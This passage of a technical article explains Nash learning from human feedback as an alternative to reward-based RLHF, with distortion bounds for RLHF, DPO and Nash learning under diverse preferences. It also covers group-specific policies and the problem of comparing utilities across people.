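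The problem also arises with curves other than the logistic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that models that turn score differences into choice probabilities assume that preferences don't cycle.

A small change in the population can also break a tie between all three rewards. If the first group grows to 34% of the population and the others shrink to 33%, X's reward rises about 0.013 above Y's and 0.027 above Z's. At β = 0.001, with a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the optimum then gives X almost every time. A similar change in favour of another group would make a different response win. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of reward-based training in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, using a slightly different population. The criticism is weaker when the KL penalty is strong. At β = 0.1, the optimum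 for the same population would give X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. It is also unclear how often people's preferences over real answers form cycles.

### Nash learning: a game between policies

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates $P(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle.

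Without a reward to maximise, they look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the chance that a response from $\pi$ is preferred to one from $\pi'$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This is a game between two players, each penalised for moving away from the reference model. It has a unique Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy and neither can gain by changing policy alone. Wang, Liu and Jin had already studied Nash equilibria of preference models.

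At the equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself. It therefore has the form of a KL-regularised optimum, with the win rate against itself as the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta}.$$

The IPO optimum has the same form, but it uses win rates against the fixed distribution that produced the dataset. In the cycle with equal groups and an even reference model, the equilibrium gives X, Y and Z a third each. If the first group grows to 34%, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is 34% each for X and Z and 32% for Y, so a small change in the population changes the policy only slightly.

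Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward because the opponent keeps changing. If each new policy simply chose the best reply to the last one, it would go from X to Z to Y and back to X forever. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, holds the opponent back towards the reference model. With learning rate η, each step has two parts:

$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}.$$

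Each step first mixes the current policy with the reference model, then raises the probability of responses that beat this mixture. With a suitably decreasing learning rate, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the policy after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps, each using exact win rates for every response. Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would require storing those policies.

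For language models, the team approximated these steps with policy gradients. The policy writes one response, the mixture writes another, and the preference model's verdict replaces the reward. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge:

| Weight of the reference model in the opponent | Preferred to the RLHF model's summaries |
|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 48.9% |
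| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (the opponent is the reference model) | 14.8% |

The policy in the last row still beat the reference model 94% of the time, so success against a weak, fixed opponent didn't reliably predict success against stronger ones. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't a fair test, because the two methods depend on different learned models and the team didn't tune the settings heavily. The experiment also doesn't test whether Nash learning serves a divided population better, though that was a large part of the argument for it.

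*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much data the game requires when a learner repeatedly fits a preference model and plays its equilibrium, without deliberately exploring uncertain responses. The learner's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in earlier results. With a fixed dataset that covers the equilibrium policy well, the number of comparisons needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

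Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the equilibrium policy can't make any response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does. This factor also multiplies the bound on the shortfall and is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the penalty is strong. The learner must also compute each equilibrium exactly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* mentions another method, EGPO, whose latest policy converges to the equilibrium, as Nash-MD's does.

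### Distortion: how much average utility a method can lose

Nash learning doesn't solve the 70/30 problem. A wins 51% of its comparisons with B, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium always gives A. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, a paper presented at NeurIPS, ask how bad such outcomes can be. They define a method's distortion as

$$\max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the learned policy}}.$$

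A distortion of 1 means that the method loses none of the achievable utility, and a distortion of 5 means that it can lose up to 80%. If KL divergence is limited, the comparison includes only policies within that limit.

Their analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y) - u(y')))$. The number κ measures how reliably choices follow utility and is the same for everyone. (Their paper calls it β, which here is the penalty coefficient.) They also consider one prompt at a time, a policy that can represent any distribution, and unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions DPO and RLHF learn the same policy. For large κ, the results are approximately:

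| Method | No limit on divergence | Limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between κ and κ²/4 | Can grow exponentially with κ |
| Nash learning | κ/2 | κ/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | κ/2 | At least κ/2 |

The exact factor for Nash learning is $\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$. If people choose a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and the factor is 2.34.

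To see why no method can do better, let κ = 10. Suppose about 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value it at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Comparisons between any two responses then split 50–50, so they can't be used to identify the special response, even though its average utility is about five times that of any other.

The proof that Nash learning achieves the same factor is short. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

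$$\sigma(\kappa(u - v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \kappa\left(\tfrac{u}{4} - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa) - \frac{1}{2}}{\kappa}.$$

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, meaning the one with the highest average utility. So when we average the inequality over people and responses, with $u$ for the Nash policy and $v$ for the best policy, the right side is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's, which is the factor above.

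RLHF's exponential losses arise when the comparisons mostly involve responses that the policy is unlikely to give. Let κ = 10 again, and suppose that nearly everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, while one person in 5,000 values only Y, at 1. If almost all comparisons are against Z, X and Y both lose nearly every time, but the few people who value Y give it slightly more wins than X, so its reward is higher. If the reference model hardly ever gives Z, a limit on the KL divergence keeps Z rare, and the policy learns to give Y rather than X, although Y's average utility is 500 times lower.

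If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion may have no limit. But Gölz and colleagues don't know how large it can be when the compared responses come from the reference model. Many developers collect data roughly this way, so the exponential result may overstate the distortion in their case.

### Different answers for different groups

The bounds so far assume one policy for everyone. If two equal groups each value only their own favourite answer, any single policy gives an average utility of half the maximum, while a policy that takes each user's group as input can reach the maximum. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to such policies. Its algorithm, GLHF, learns from one comparison per user and asymptotically achieves the optimal distortion factor for every group at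 once, even when groups overlap. For groups whose members share a favourite response, distortion can approach 1.

In an experiment using people's ratings of four coffees, the algorithm's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The formal guarantee is much looser. With four responses, five groups, no effective limit on divergence and 100,000 comparisons, it allows a rival policy to win up to 66% of comparisons within a group that makes up a fifth of users, even when the algorithm chooses which pairs to compare.

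The developer has to define the groups before training, and the system must know which ones each user belongs to. If group membership doesn't help predict people's preferences, the worst-case factor is the same as for a single policy. Giving each group its own answer also doesn't settle disagreements about requests that could harm third parties, such as whether to explain how to pick a lock.

### Can utilities be added up?

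Average utility makes sense only if one person's unit is worth the same as another's, and comparisons can't establish this. In the 70/30 example, the minority's gap of 10 means they choose B almost every time. They may care ten times as much as the majority, or they may care equally and answer more consistently. In that second case their gap is really 1, and average utility favours A by 0.4 instead of B by 2.3. Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. rule out the second explanation by assuming that κ is the same for everyone.

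The distortion ratio also depends on where zero lies on each person's utility scale, even though moving zero doesn't affect their choices. Dividing the example's utilities by 10 gives a majority that values A at 0.1 and B at 0, and a minority that values A at 0 and B at 1. Always giving B then yields 4.3 times the average utility of always giving A. If the majority instead values A at 1 and B at 0.9, every choice probability stays the same but the ratio falls to 1.3. The proven bound holds on either scale, but the ratio in a particular case depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero.

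Even if utilities were comparable, developers would have to decide how to weigh them. In the original example, majority rule, the Borda count and Nash learning all favour A. Maximising average utility favours B, as does minimising the largest loss to any group. Preference matching would give A 51% of the time and B 49%. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population, and they leave fairness to future work. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every preference-training objective implicitly contains a rule for making collective decisions. A developer who pools everyone's labels and trains an ordinary reward model has therefore chosen, perhaps unknowingly, something close to a Borda count.
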